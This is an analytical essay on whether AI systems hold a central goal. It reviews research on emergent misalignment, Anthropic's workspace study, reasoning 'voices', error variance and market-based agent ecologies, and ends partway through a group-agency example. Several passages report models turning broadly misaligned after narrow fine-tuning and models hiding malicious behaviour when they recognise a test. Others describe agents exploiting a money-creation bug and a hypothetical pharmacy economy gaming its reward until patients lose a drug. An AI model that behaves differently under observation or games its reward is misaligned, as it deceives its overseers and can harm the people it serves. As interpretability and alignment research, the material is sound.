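Fine-tuning on one narrow task can change a model's behaviour well beyond that task. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to complete programs with insecure code, and it then gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and social views. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises this study. Later experiments replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports, and produced the same effect in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma model families.

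If insecure code can change what a model writes about power, the two presumably share something inside it. One of the later experiments suggests that the shared part may be quite simple. It produced the effect with a rank-1 adapter, a small addition that leaves the network's original numbers alone. If *W* is one of the network's tables of numbers and *v* is the activity entering it, the adapter changes the output from *Wv* to

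*Wv* + (*a* · *v*) *b*

where *a* and *b* are two lists of learned numbers. The input determines how much of *b* the adapter adds, but the addition always lies along *b*. A single direction could hardly hold detailed new opinions on power, medicine and money. More likely, the training strengthened something that the model had already learned from its original text.

One candidate for a central place for goals is a persona, the model's representation of a type of character. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* notes earlier findings that personality traits correspond to directions in a model's internal activity, and that researchers can strengthen or weaken a trait by moving the activity along its direction. The 2026 steering paper finds that adding a chosen direction while the model runs can also induce emergent misalignment, so the direction is a cause of the behaviour.

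Emergent misalignment looks more like a character trait than a goal. A cruel person may be cruel in whatever situation comes up without trying to achieve anything, whereas someone with the goal of stealing drugs from a hospital would be polite to the pharmacist for as long as politeness helped. Models with emergent misalignment resemble the cruel person more than the thief, since they give bad answers on unrelated subjects and can still refuse direct requests for harm. Nothing in these results shows a model choosing different means to reach one bad outcome.

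The effect is also uneven. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity on the test questions before any narrow fine-tuning, and used it to predict, to some extent, how aligned each answer would be afterwards. So the damage depends partly on how the model already represented each question. They also found that fine-tuning shifts the activity in overlapping ways on the training examples and the test questions, which fits the idea of a shared direction. But other researchers have found ways to teach a model the narrow task without making it broadly misaligned, by adding a penalty during fine-tuning.

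### A shared workspace

The most direct evidence of something central inside a language model concerns its memory. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) start from a neuroscience theory that the brain has many specialised processes working in parallel, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace they can all read. The researchers looked for a part of Claude's internal activity that plays a similar role, and they take no position on whether the model has experiences.

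Their method measures which words the activity in a given layer makes the model more likely to say, now or later. For each layer ℓ they calculate

*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> = E[ ∂*h*<sub>final, *t*′</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>ℓ, *t*</sub> ]

Here *h*<sub>ℓ, *t*</sub> is the activity in layer ℓ at position *t* in the text, and *h*<sub>final, *t*′</sub> is the activity in the last layer at the same position or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change in the first would change the second. E is the average over positions and a thousand sample texts. Multiplying a layer's activity by *J*<sub>ℓ</sub>, then applying the step the model normally uses to pick its next word, gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. The averaging picks out what the model is disposed to write about in general, rather than what it is writing in one text.

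When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, its answer contained only the count. The high-scoring words in its middle layers included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers call the part of the model's activity that their scoring method captures the J-space. It holds only a few concepts at a time, but many parts of the network read from it and write to it. In an example from Anthropic's summary, once "France" is active there, the model can use it to recall a capital, a currency or a continent.

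When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. In some safety tests, the space contained words such as "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the test as a test. Removing these words could bring out malicious behaviour that had stayed hidden. This is an important causal result, but the removed words work like a belief about the situation rather than a goal.

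Two other results come closer to goals. In a model that had learned to write malicious code, the words "secretly" and "trick" appeared in the J-space. The researchers already knew what the model had been trained to do, so this is a promising correlate but not yet a discovery of an unknown aim. In the second result, the researchers taught a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. It then behaved better in the same situations even when nobody interrupted, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space. Removing those words' representations undid most of the improvement, so the researchers could both install and remove an internal pattern that affects conduct. But honesty is a standard for how to act rather than an outcome to bring about, so this too seems closer to a trait than to a goal.

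A workspace could hold goals, just as Soar's working memory holds its current goals along with much else. The evidence therefore bears mainly on whether the model has one decision process or many. If most deliberate reasoning passes through one small shared memory, that is a good reason to treat a single model as a unified mind, but the memory may not contain anything that specifies the model's overall purpose. Its contents also change from word to word, so a lasting goal would have to be stored elsewhere or reappear whenever it was relevant.

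Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the method finds only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, and that its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces outside experts whom the company invited to respond. Two of them, Dehaene and Naccache, had helped develop the theory of the brain that inspired the work. They wrote their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), while the paper was still being revised, partly in response to their questions, so it is closer to peer review than to an independent replication. Hugging Face's *J-Space* tries a small example on an open model, and argues that the findings don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

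### Voices in a chain of reasoning

If a model's reasoning is a debate among several agents, one shared memory might not be enough to make it a single mind. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* claims that reasoning models do debate in this way. It compares two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with ordinary models from the same families on 8,262 problems, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to mark signs of conversation in the reasoning. After adjustment for length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 34.5 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart's to pose questions and answer them, and 21.3 points more likely to shift perspective. In one chemistry problem, Gemini identified five perspectives, including a sceptical checker and an expert in recalling similar reactions.

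The researchers tested this judge on transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its counts of the speakers correlated strongly with the true numbers (0.86), and it assigned 82 per cent of the words to the right person when there were two speakers and 69 per cent when there were four. So it is fairly good at telling separate people apart, but the voices in one network's reasoning may not really be separate.

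An intervention provides stronger evidence. In a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the researchers found a feature (a direction in the model's internal activity) that is active on expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". They strengthened it while the model solved arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, and the reasoning contained more questions, conflicts and changes of perspective. Strengthening randomly chosen features helped much less.

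This shows that a conversational habit can cause better reasoning. It is weaker evidence that the model normally solves the puzzles through conversation, because pushing the same feature the other way lowered accuracy only to 23.8 per cent. The steering also made the model check its work more often, which a single careful thinker would do too. More importantly, the perspectives disagree about the method but share the goal of reaching 32. Sub-agents with their own goals would sometimes have to pursue different outcomes, and the experiment contains no such case.

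### Bias and variance

*The Hot Mess of AI* challenges the idea of a central goal in a different way, by asking whether models fail consistently. A system that competently pursues the wrong goal should make the same kind of mistake each time. If its mistakes differ from one attempt to the next, a wrong goal is a poor explanation of them. Hägele and colleagues therefore split a model's error into two parts:

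error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, and it runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose the right order is 200 vials. A model that always orders 260 has a squared bias of 3,600 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that orders 140 half the time and 260 the other half is right on average, but has a variance of 3,600 and an error-incoherence of 1. A third model that orders 200 half the time and 260 the other half averages 230, so its squared bias and variance are both 900 and its error-incoherence is 0.5. The first model might have a wrong goal, such as keeping too large a reserve, but there is no sign of a wrong goal in the second model's orders.

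The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the split that compares probabilities instead of quantities. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more of its error came from variance. The same was true when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, although the two groups were about equally accurate. This suggests that the pattern doesn't arise only because hard questions need more reasoning.

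The effect of size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest, though this trend was noisy. In another experiment, networks of various sizes learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so in this toy setting their grasp of the goal improved faster than their consistency in pursuing it.

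Hägele and colleagues predict from this that failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The measurements support a narrower conclusion, because errors can have high variance even when the goal never changes. A student who badly wants to pass an exam will still guess when she doesn't know the answer, and her guesses will vary. The researchers partly allow for this by letting the leading models express uncertainty as probabilities, but the score still doesn't separate unsteady aims from missing knowledge.

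Error-incoherence is also a ratio, the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as a model becomes steadier. If squared bias falls from 8 to 1 while variance falls from 4 to 2, the score rises from a third to two thirds. Most of the tasks also had a clear right answer, so there was little chance of training a model towards the wrong thing. Hägele and colleagues say that where developers specify the training objective badly, the resulting bias could come to dominate as models improve.

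When the researchers averaged *E* answers from o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to 1/*E* and bias stayed the same. Averaging works for exam questions, but not for actions already taken, such as a hospital's orders for antibiotics.

The scatter is compatible with the orderly preferences that Mazeika and colleagues found, because the two studies measure different things. *Utility Engineering* averages many one-letter answers, which hides most of the variance. *The Hot Mess of AI* measures the variance directly and finds that its share of the error grows over long stretches of reasoning and action, which one-letter answers leave out. A model could therefore have a stable average ranking of outcomes and still be unreliable at bringing any of them about.

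### What would count as a goal store

A single language model belongs in the top row of the two-by-two table of designs, which is for systems with one decision process. One network writes one stream of text from one context, and the evidence for a shared workspace also supports this placement. The voices in the model's reasoning are not a reason to move it to the bottom row, at least until someone shows that they pursue different outcomes.

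A language model's column depends on which goal is meant. For its current task, the instruction is a component that states the goal, so a model with an instruction belongs on the left, near the classical planner, although no fixed procedure makes it follow the instruction. Its standing tendencies, such as what it refuses to do or whose lives it ranks higher, belong on the right unless someone has written them into its instructions. So far, researchers have observed these tendencies as regularities in the model's choices and as traits they can steer.

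To show that a model has a goal store, researchers would have to find a pattern that specifies an outcome and show that editing that pattern changes what the model does. Suppose they find a pattern in the pharmacy model that seems to stand for "no drug runs out" and replace it with one that stands for "no drug expires on the shelf". If the pattern is a goal store, the model should place smaller orders. It should also take steps that nobody trained it to take for this purpose, such as asking the wards to use older vials first, while still forecasting delivery times as accurately as before. The pattern would be a trait if only the tone of the model's emails to suppliers changed, and a correlate if nothing changed.

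The behaviour should also depend on the facts. Suppose the model learns that the supplier fills small orders with stock about to expire. A system that consults the new goal should now place larger orders, because that would avoid waste. One that only associates "expiry" with "order less" would keep ordering less. Yudkowsky drew the same distinction between value that follows predictions and value that spreads by association.

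Mazeika and colleagues found that in larger models, the utility of a step such as working hard matched its usual chance of leading to a good outcome such as a promotion. The match disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic chances, for instance that hard work makes promotion less likely. So the utilities follow familiar causes and effects, but the result doesn't show that a model recalculates them when the causes change.

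A failed search would be less conclusive than a successful one, because even if editing a pattern had no effect, the goal might still be spread over many patterns that support one another, as in Loosemore's swarm.

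## Agent ecologies that act without a central goal

An agent ecology has no goal store, so its parts need some other way to work towards a common result. The designer can decide in advance which part acts in which situation, or let the parts compete for rewards until a useful order develops. If they compete, whoever sets the rewards strongly influences what the ecology ends up doing.

### From fixed priorities to earned ones

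Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, developed the subsumption architecture in the mid-1980s. It divides a robot's control system into layers, each of which connects sensors to motors. One layer keeps the robot away from obstacles, another makes it wander and a third sends it towards distant places. The engineer decides in advance which layers can override the signals of others, and wires those priorities in. Such a robot may explore a whole building without hitting anything, although no layer has that as its goal. But the robot doesn't learn its priorities, so the engineer has to foresee the conflicts between layers.

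John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, wanted each part's priority to depend on its contribution to the system's success. His classifier systems contain many simple rules that respond to messages by posting further messages. Each rule has a strength, and rules that match the current messages bid part of their strength for the right to act. In the bucket brigade, Holland's method of credit assignment, a winning rule passes the strength it bid to the rules whose messages triggered it. Rules that are active when the system succeeds receive strength from the environment.

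Suppose one rule opens a door, a second walks through it and a third picks up a prize. After the first success, only the third rule is richer. Next time it bids more, and that bid goes to the second rule, which can then pay more to the first. After several rounds, the door-opening rule has also earned something, although the environment never paid it directly.

Baum and Durdanovic (2000) say in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* that, in practice, the chains were rarely stable beyond a few rules. They blame the way classifier systems share out rewards. Many rules are active at once, so a rule can collect a share of the reward by being active when it arrives, even if the rule's action did harm.

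### The Hayek machine

Eric Baum's remedy was to let only one agent own the whole world at a time. *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (Baum, 1996) introduced the Hayek machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices coordinate people whose knowledge no central authority could collect. Each agent is a small computer program with some money. In the later version that Baum built with Igor Durdanovic, the agents bid for ownership of the world in an auction.

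1. Each agent simulates its program on the current state of the world and calculates a value for the result.
2. It bids that value or all its money, whichever is less.
3. The highest bidder pays its bid to the winner of the previous auction and takes over the world.
4. The new owner acts, collects any reward and receives the winning bid in the next auction.

If *b*<sub>*i*</sub> is the winning bid in auction *i* and *r*<sub>*i*</sub> is the reward that follows, the winner's wealth changes by

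Δ*w*<sub>*i*</sub> = *r*<sub>*i*</sub> + *b*<sub>*i*+1</sub> − *b*<sub>*i*</sub>

The first agents are random programs. An agent with more than ten times the standard starting capital creates a mutated copy of itself, gives the copy its starting capital and takes about a tenth of the copy's profits. All agents pay a small tax on the computing they use. The machine removes any agent whose wealth falls below its starting capital, so a newcomer that loses money on its first action disappears at once.

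One of the chains that Baum and Durdanovic recorded comes from Rush Hour, a commercial puzzle in which the player slides cars around a six-by-six grid until a marked car can leave. Four agents solved puzzle 20 in five turns, for a reward of 13. Leaving out the tax and the creators' shares, they made these gains and losses:

| Turn | Agent | Pays | Receives | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1052 | 6.75 | 7.37 | 0.62 |
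| 2 | A1011 | 7.37 | 9.21 | 1.84 |
| 3 | A1006 | 9.21 | 13.74 | 4.53 |
| 4 | A1198 | 13.74 | 13.85 | 0.11 |
| 5 | A1198 | 13.85 | 13.00 | −0.85 |

Only the last turn earned a reward from the puzzle. A1052 still made a profit, because its 14 actions left the cars in a position for which A1011 would pay more than A1052 had paid. A1198 bought the world from itself on the last turn and bid slightly too much, though it made a profit on other puzzles. The gains add up to 6.25, which is the reward minus the first bid, because all the other payments cancel out.

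Suppose a new agent can reach the same position as A1006 but bids 12 instead of 9.21. It wins the third auction, pays 12 to A1011 and still gains 1.74. A1011's gain rises from 1.84 to 4.63, so some of the reward has passed to the agent one step earlier in the chain. An agent that bid 12 but left the cars in a position for which the next bidder would pay only 7 would lose 5. Bids therefore move towards the reward that an action is likely to lead to. Baum describes the market price as a learned estimate of this future reward.

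### A thousand agents copying a stack

Baum's main test was Blocks World, a harder version of the tower-building task that Minsky's Builder performs. The machine sees a target stack of *n* coloured blocks and three other stacks that between them contain the same set of colours. It has to copy the target onto one of the three, moving one block at a time, and then declare that it has finished. It earns *n* for a correct copy and nothing otherwise. With 200 blocks and three colours there are 3<sup>200</sup> possible targets, so the machine can't succeed by memorising solutions.

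Baum and Durdanovic started with single blocks and raised the height as the machine improved. After a few hundred thousand problems it solved virtually all those with 100 blocks, and the best run solved almost 90 per cent of those with 200. By then it had a thousand or more agents, and hundreds of them might act in turn on one problem. Most of them calculated their bids with a formula close to

bid = *A* × *c* + *B*

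where *c* is the number of blocks that would be correct after the agent had acted, counting up from the bottom, and *A* and *B* are roughly constant for each agent.

The agents had divided into three types, though nobody designed this division of labour. At the start of a problem *c* is low, so a "cleaner", whose *B* is positive, wins the auction and removes wrong blocks from the stack. Hundreds of "stackers" then try different shuffles, and the one that would add the most correct blocks bids the most. When the copy is complete, most other moves would spoil it and so attract low bids. A "closer" then wins and declares the problem finished.

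The best competing learning method, a neural network, solved problems with up to eight blocks on an easier version of the task. Genetic programming, which breeds whole programs instead of an economy of small ones, reached about four or five. Planning programs had solved problems with 100 blocks, but those problems were simpler, and a planner has to be given the goal, which Hayek had to discover from rewards.

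The 200-block result depended on an instruction the programmers had supplied that calculates *c*. Without it, the machine solved problems of about 50 blocks using an approximation. After Baum and Durdanovic added an instruction that chooses at random between two pieces of code, the agents evolved the exact formula for *c* themselves. But they ran so slowly that after a week they could reliably solve only 20-block problems.

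The same approach solved 15 of the 40 Rush Hour puzzles over all runs, but never more than nine at once. It unscrambled about half of a Rubik's cube before it stopped improving. Baum and Durdanovic think the next useful piece of code was too long for evolution to find. Dividing a problem among agents makes the search easier, but evolution still has to find each agent's code.

### Why the money has to add up

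Baum and Durdanovic attribute their success to two conditions. Everything has an owner who can refuse to sell, and any money one agent pays goes to another agent. If agents also accept only profitable deals, a newcomer can make money only by increasing the total reward the economy receives from the world. In Holland's system, by contrast, a rule can take a larger share of the reward while reducing the total.

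An owner in the Hayek machine keeps its property by outbidding everyone else, which costs nothing because it pays itself. Some classifier-system researchers had recommended choosing the winner at random instead, with each bidder's chance proportional to its bid. If the owner bids 9 and a rival bids 3, the rival then wins a quarter of the time and pays 3 for something the owner values at 9. When Baum and Durdanovic made only this change, the machine never solved problems of more than six blocks, even with the instruction that calculates *c*.

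They also broke the conservation of money, sometimes by accident. When a bug or outside funding for new agents let the economy create money, the agents soon exploited it and stopped cooperating on the problems. When the tax was too high, the economy collapsed into more or less random agents. These runs are good controls because each changes one rule in a system that otherwise works. They also show that the agents solved puzzles only while doing so made them money.

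### Webmind

*The Webmind AI Engine* (Goertzel, 2001) describes Ben Goertzel's far more ambitious attempt from the same years, a design for a general intelligence in which thought emerges from a network of "actors". Some actors are nodes, which stand for things such as texts, concepts and procedures. Others are links between nodes, or "wanderers" that travel the network creating new links. Important nodes get more computing time and pass some of their importance to their neighbours. The system deletes nodes that stay unimportant, and combines or splits others to make new ones.

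Webmind was to start with a few basic goals set by its designers, such as making users happy, creating new information and keeping its memory from filling up. It would then create further goals that served or generalised the existing ones, run procedures that it expected to achieve the important goals, and give credit to procedures that worked. Goertzel also planned a happiness node, whose value would rise when the system's users were happy, when the system discovered something interesting, or when someone pressed a reward button. As the system matured, its designers would change the definition of happiness by hand.

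Webmind was therefore a mixed design, with declared goals inside an ecology. An inspector could have listed the goals, but the shifting importance of thousands of nodes would have determined which of them the system acted on. (Goertzel's later designs organise goals in explicit hierarchies.)

At its peak, the project employed 50 scientists and engineers on four continents. By 2001 they had written much of the code, but the architecture was probably too slow and used too much memory to run all of the system's core. They had yet to test many of the processes in realistic situations or in interesting combinations. The settings of different parts affected one another, which made them hard to tune, and the team had to tune and debug at the same time. Webmind Inc. failed in late March 2001, when the market for technology start-ups collapsed. Goertzel still hoped to finish a first version within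 two years if the team found new funding.

Nobody had run the full design, so the company's failure is not evidence that intelligence can't emerge from such a network. The engineering trouble is more informative. Engineers can learn only a limited amount by testing the parts of such a system one at a time, because each part, in Goertzel's words, "gains its meaning largely from its interaction with the other parts".

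### Economy of Minds

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses Baum's auctions with language-model agents instead of his small programs. Each agent has a bid, a bank balance and two prompts. The first prompt is a yes-or-no question to the model about whether the agent should act in the present situation, and the second contains instructions for what to do if the agent wins. The highest bidder among the agents that get a yes acts next. As in the Hayek machine, the winner pays its bid to the previous winner and keeps any reward.

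In each experiment, all the agents run on the same base model, which is never retrained. They differ only in their prompts, bids, wealth and restrictions, such as which tools they may use. Baum's first agents were random code, whereas these start with a model that can already read instructions and do some mathematics. The experiments therefore test how well a market organises capable parts, and provide little evidence about whether intelligence can come from mindless ones.

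Each agent's bid here is fixed, whereas an agent in the Hayek machine calculates a new bid for each situation. The first time a new agent tries to act, the system sets its bid slightly above those of its rivals, so that it gets at least one trial. Agents pay rent at intervals, and the system removes those that run out of money. A language model writes the replacements' prompts by varying those of a rich agent or correcting those of a failed one. When training ends, the researchers freeze the population and use the auction only to choose which agent acts.

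They prove that the highest surviving bid for a recurring situation settles close to the expected payoff of the best available agent, provided that payoffs are stable and good newcomers keep appearing. They also show that a cartel can survive if it doesn't lose money to outsiders, because payments among its members cancel out.

The five tasks were competition mathematics, research in company filings, open-ended scientific questions, fitting neural-network calculations onto a chip, and writing a program that sends data cheaply between cloud-computing regions. The researchers deliberately limited the agents. In mathematics, each could write only 64 to 256 tokens (words or parts of words) per turn, and in the company filings task, each had only one of four tools. In three of the tasks, the main comparison was with a single agent that had the same base model but no such limits.

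| Task and measure | Economy of Minds | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, % correct (Llama-3.1-8B) | 43.9 on average, 57.0 at best | Single agent 51.9 |
| Finance, % correct | 52.5 on average, 65.0 at best | Single agent 45.0, debating agents 50.0 |
| Science, % correct | 8.5 on average, 20.0 at best | Agents that share experience: 1.8 on average, 5.0 at best |
| Chip design, energy × delay (lower is better) | 39.3 | Single agent 43.1, specialised search program 80.2 |
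| Cloud transfer, cost (lower is better) | 673 on average, 657 at best | Evolutionary coding agent 930 |

The best-known result is the rise in the mathematics score from 15.9 to 57.0 per cent, which John (2026) reports in *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, an article for Harvard's Kempner Institute. But 57.0 is the best result, and the average is eight points below the single agent's score. The finance and science tests had only 20 questions each, so the average lead over a single agent in finance is one and a half questions. In chip design, most of the improvement over the specialised program came from using a language model at all, and the economy added a smaller gain.

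The cloud task is the best evidence for the market. The coding agent used the same base model as the economy and ten times as many rounds, but its program still cost far more to run. A group of agents without a market, given as many attempts as the economy had training rounds, reduced the cost only to 999.

Qi and colleagues also tested the system without some of its parts in the finance task. Average accuracy fell from 52.5 to 48.0 per cent without the auction, a difference of less than one question. It fell to 33.5 per cent when they stopped copying successful agents, and to 26.0 per cent when they stopped making corrected versions of failed ones. At least in this task, copying and correcting agents mattered much more than the auction.

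In the science task, some of the checking moved from "verifier" agents to "executer" agents during training. An early success took ten turns, with a verifier repeatedly checking an executer's work. Later executers were prompted to check their own results, for instance by putting an answer back into the original equations. One later problem took only three turns, and the verifiers in the population declined to act. But when the researchers added an agent with all four tools to the finance task, it multiplied briefly and then shrank back to a single agent, while the specialists increased.

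The populations were small, with 10 to 17 agents according to John, and people still wrote the rules of the market. The researchers have not yet compared the economy with a single model given the same amount of computing, so some of the economy's advantage could come from using the model more.

### The reward outside the agents

None of the block-stacking agents has the goal of copying the target. A cleaner removes a few blocks and may do nothing after that. The goal is in the line of code that pays *n* for a correct copy and nothing otherwise. That line is part of the agents' environment, and all their income comes from it. Over many auctions, it determines which agents survive, and the survivors together copy the stack.

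The reward rule is therefore a hidden centre of the ecology, but it isn't a goal store, because Hayek's agents never read it. It only makes them richer or poorer after they act. The programmers wrote the goal down, but not in a form the machine can read, so for the machine it remains an implicit goal.

Selection leaves traces of the reward inside the agents. The stackers' bids depend on the number of correct blocks, and someone who inspected their formulas could probably guess what the machine was for. The traces are easier to read in Economy of Minds, whose agents work from English prompts and can also see the task. In the cloud task, the agent that requests an official score started with an instruction to wake up whenever there was new code. After several wasted requests, its successor had a rewritten prompt with an instruction to ask only if there was "a real chance of improvement". The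 new prompt doesn't define improvement, which still depends on the scoring program.

### A pharmacy that pays for savings

Suppose the hospital trains an economy of this kind to buy its antibiotic. Each time the drug is due for reordering, the economy earns £3,000 minus whatever it spends on 200 vials. The managers leave shortages out of the reward because the drug has never run out.

At first there is only the usual supplier, which charges £2,000 and delivers in five days. A stock agent bids 600 for the right to start an order when 140 vials are left. A careful buyer, which uses only suppliers that can deliver before the stock runs out, then bids 900. It places the order and collects a reward of 1,000. The stock agent gains 300 and the careful buyer 100.

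The new supplier now offers the vials for £1,600 with delivery in nine days, and a mutation produces a buyer that always takes the lowest price. This buyer bids 950, earns 1,400 and gains 450. The stock agent also does better, gaining 350. The hospital has no antibiotic for two days, but no agent loses money because of it.

The cheap buyer grows rich and produces copies, which bid against one another. Once the winning bid passes 1,000, the careful buyer can't win an auction without losing money. If it has 200 left and pays rent of 10 per order, it is bankrupt after 21 orders. In the earlier pharmacy ecology, a person wrote the rule to use the cheapest supplier. Here selection spreads that rule and removes the agent that would have prevented the shortages. A further mutation might produce an agent that buys nothing and earns the full 3,000.

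Both of Baum's conditions can hold throughout the story. Each order has one owner at a time, and every payment between agents reaches the recipient in full. But no agent owns the wards' supply of antibiotics, so none loses money when the supply runs out. The conditions make agents serve the reward, but the managers still have to choose a reward that benefits the hospital.

They could subtract £5,000 from the reward for each day without the drug, the same price that the planner used in the unified pharmacy. With the same delivery risks as before, an order from the usual supplier would then earn 500 on average, and one from the new supplier would lose 7,600. But the new rule doesn't immediately change the agents' bids. The cheap buyer's bid still reflects what it used to earn, so it wins the next auction, and the hospital probably has another shortage before the penalty bankrupts the buyer.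 Its copies may cause several more before a careful buyer evolves again. If the hospital had frozen the population after training, as Qi and colleagues did for their tests, the new reward would change nothing until training restarted. A planner with a goal store would use the new price for its next order.

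## Whether a group of agents can have a goal of its own

Baum's block-stacking agents reliably copied the target, and saying that the group was trying to copy it could mean three things. It could mean only that the group regularly produces the same outcome, or that describing the group as pursuing the outcome helps an observer predict what it will do. It could also mean that the group represents the outcome and corrects its course towards it, trying another route when one fails.

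In the pharmacy ecology, one of these claims can be true while another is false. During the years without shortages, someone who assumes that the system is trying to prevent them can predict its orders fairly well. When the nine-day supplier appears, the same person would expect the system to order earlier or return to the old supplier. It does neither, because it has no representation of shortages.

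In *Hierarchical Agency*, a dialogue with Claude about agents composed of other agents, Kulveit asks whether it makes sense to model the collective as an agent. He takes this way of predicting behaviour from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called it the intentional stance. He accepts examples from Claude in which it often makes sense for an ant colony or a corporation, but not for a random crowd. He says he has no satisfactory account of what makes something a real higher-level agent. How useful the model is also depends on who is predicting. An engineer who can trace every ordering rule in the pharmacy doesn't need to assume a group goal, but a nurse who sees only the shelves might find it helpful.

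### Drexler's argument against automatic group agents

People who discuss AI safety have often assumed that a system of rational agents must amount to one larger rational agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) calls the case for this "extraordinarily weak". In his alternative, comprehensive AI services, general intelligence belongs to a large collection of services, such as translation, design and prediction. Some services develop new ones, so the collection can grow to cover almost any task without one system that does everything. A translation service does not need to seek more ability, because development services handle improvements to translation.

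Drexler's argument starts from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which concerns choices between gambles. It assumes four things about an agent's preferences:

- The agent can compare any two gambles.
- If it prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C*, it prefers *A* to *C*.
- In that case, some mixture of *A* and *C* is exactly as good to it as *B*.
- If it prefers *A* to *B*, it still does when each is only one part of a larger gamble and the rest of the gamble is the same.

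The theorem is that there is then a utility function *U* such that the agent ranks gambles by their expected utility, the same weighted sum that the pharmacy's planner used. The agent's choices determine *U* except for its zero point and scale. Doubling every utility, or adding 100 to each, changes no choices, much as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

Drexler then argues roughly as follows.

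1. An agent violates these conditions only if no utility function at all fits its choices. An agent that never acts satisfies them, as does one that values all outcomes equally or one that acts only once.
2. A fixed function, such as a translator that turns one text into another, cannot violate them either, however much knowledge and reasoning it uses.
3. Almost any level of intelligence can serve almost any goal (Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis), including a goal that ends with one small task. A highly intelligent, rational service therefore need not have broad ambitions.
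4. There is no canonical way to add up the utilities of several agents.
5. Rational agents that interact may fail to reach an efficient outcome, meaning one that nobody could improve for one agent without making it worse for another.
6. An outsider can communicate with one member of a group and not with another, whereas treating the group as a single agent assumes that this is impossible.
7. A system of rational agents therefore need not act as one agent that maximises a utility function.

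Each agent's utility scale is arbitrary, but the result of adding utilities depends on it. Suppose a stock agent gives the usual supplier a utility of 1 and the new one 0, while a buying agent gives them 0 and 2. The new supplier wins by 2 to 1. If the stock agent's utilities are 10 and 0 instead, the usual supplier wins by 10 to 2, although each agent on its own would still make the same choices. Somebody has to set an exchange rate between the agents, as the pharmacy's managers did when they priced a day without the antibiotic at £5,000.

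The point about efficiency is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the ordering agents of two hospitals share a supplier with limited stock. If both order what they need, each scores 3. If only one hoards, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. If both hoard, each scores 1. Hoarding scores more whatever the other agent does, so two rational agents both hoard and get 1 each when they could have had 3. A single agent that cared about both scores would not choose this.

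A group can violate the theorem's conditions even when every member satisfies them. Suppose one agent ranks three suppliers *A*, *B*, *C*, a second ranks them *B*, *C*, *A*, and a third ranks them *C*, *A*, *B*. By two votes to one, the group prefers *A* to *B*, *B* to *C*, and *C* to *A*, and no utility function can represent this cycle.

These examples show that a group *need not* maximise a utility function, but not whether a particular group does. The theorem's conditions are also easy for a group to satisfy, since any group that acts only once satisfies them. A commenter on Kulveit's dialogue proposes a similarly permissive definition, on which a decision shows intent if some belief and some utility function would make it the single best choice. Two agents that each toss a coin can then have intent individually, if each believes that the other's move depends on its own. The pair cannot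 have collective intent, because a random mixture is never better than the best of the definite choices in it. But any pair of agents that make definite choices does have collective intent, so the definition is surely too broad.

Being able to address members separately also doesn't settle whether the group has a goal of its own. A journalist can interview two employees who disagree about their company's policy, and the company may still have one. Drexler's claim that fixed functions cannot negotiate or adapt to another agent's purpose is also outdated. It is true of a simple translator, but a language model, whose learned numbers also stay fixed during use, can negotiate within a conversation because its input includes other agents' messages.

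Drexler accepts that group agents are possible. He says that people could combine services into a unitary general AI, and that evolution produced powerful agents from lesser cognitive systems. He therefore considers the unintended emergence of troublesome agents a real concern. He also sees "no bright line between agents and non-agents", and recommends that researchers study groups of services using theories of agents as well as ordinary engineering methods.

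### Three pharmacy agents take a vote

List and Pettit (2011) argue in *Group Agency* that some groups are agents over and above their members. On their account, an agent has states that represent how things are, has states that specify how it requires things to be, and can act on its surroundings when the two do not match. A group that meets these conditions does more than produce a regular outcome. List and Pettit hold that facts about the members fix all the facts about the group, so their argument does not involve a collective spirit.

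Their main evidence is the discursive dilemma. Pettit developed it in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) from a puzzle that Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had identified in the decisions of courts with several judges. The dilemma can also arise in a hospital pharmacy. Suppose that three agents decide by majority vote whether to switch to a new supplier, and all accept the rule that the hospital should switch if and only if the supplier's deliveries will arrive in time and its vials meet the hospital's standard.

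| | Deliveries in time? | Vials up to standard? | Switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock agent | Yes | No | No |
| Quality agent | No | Yes | No |
| Price agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
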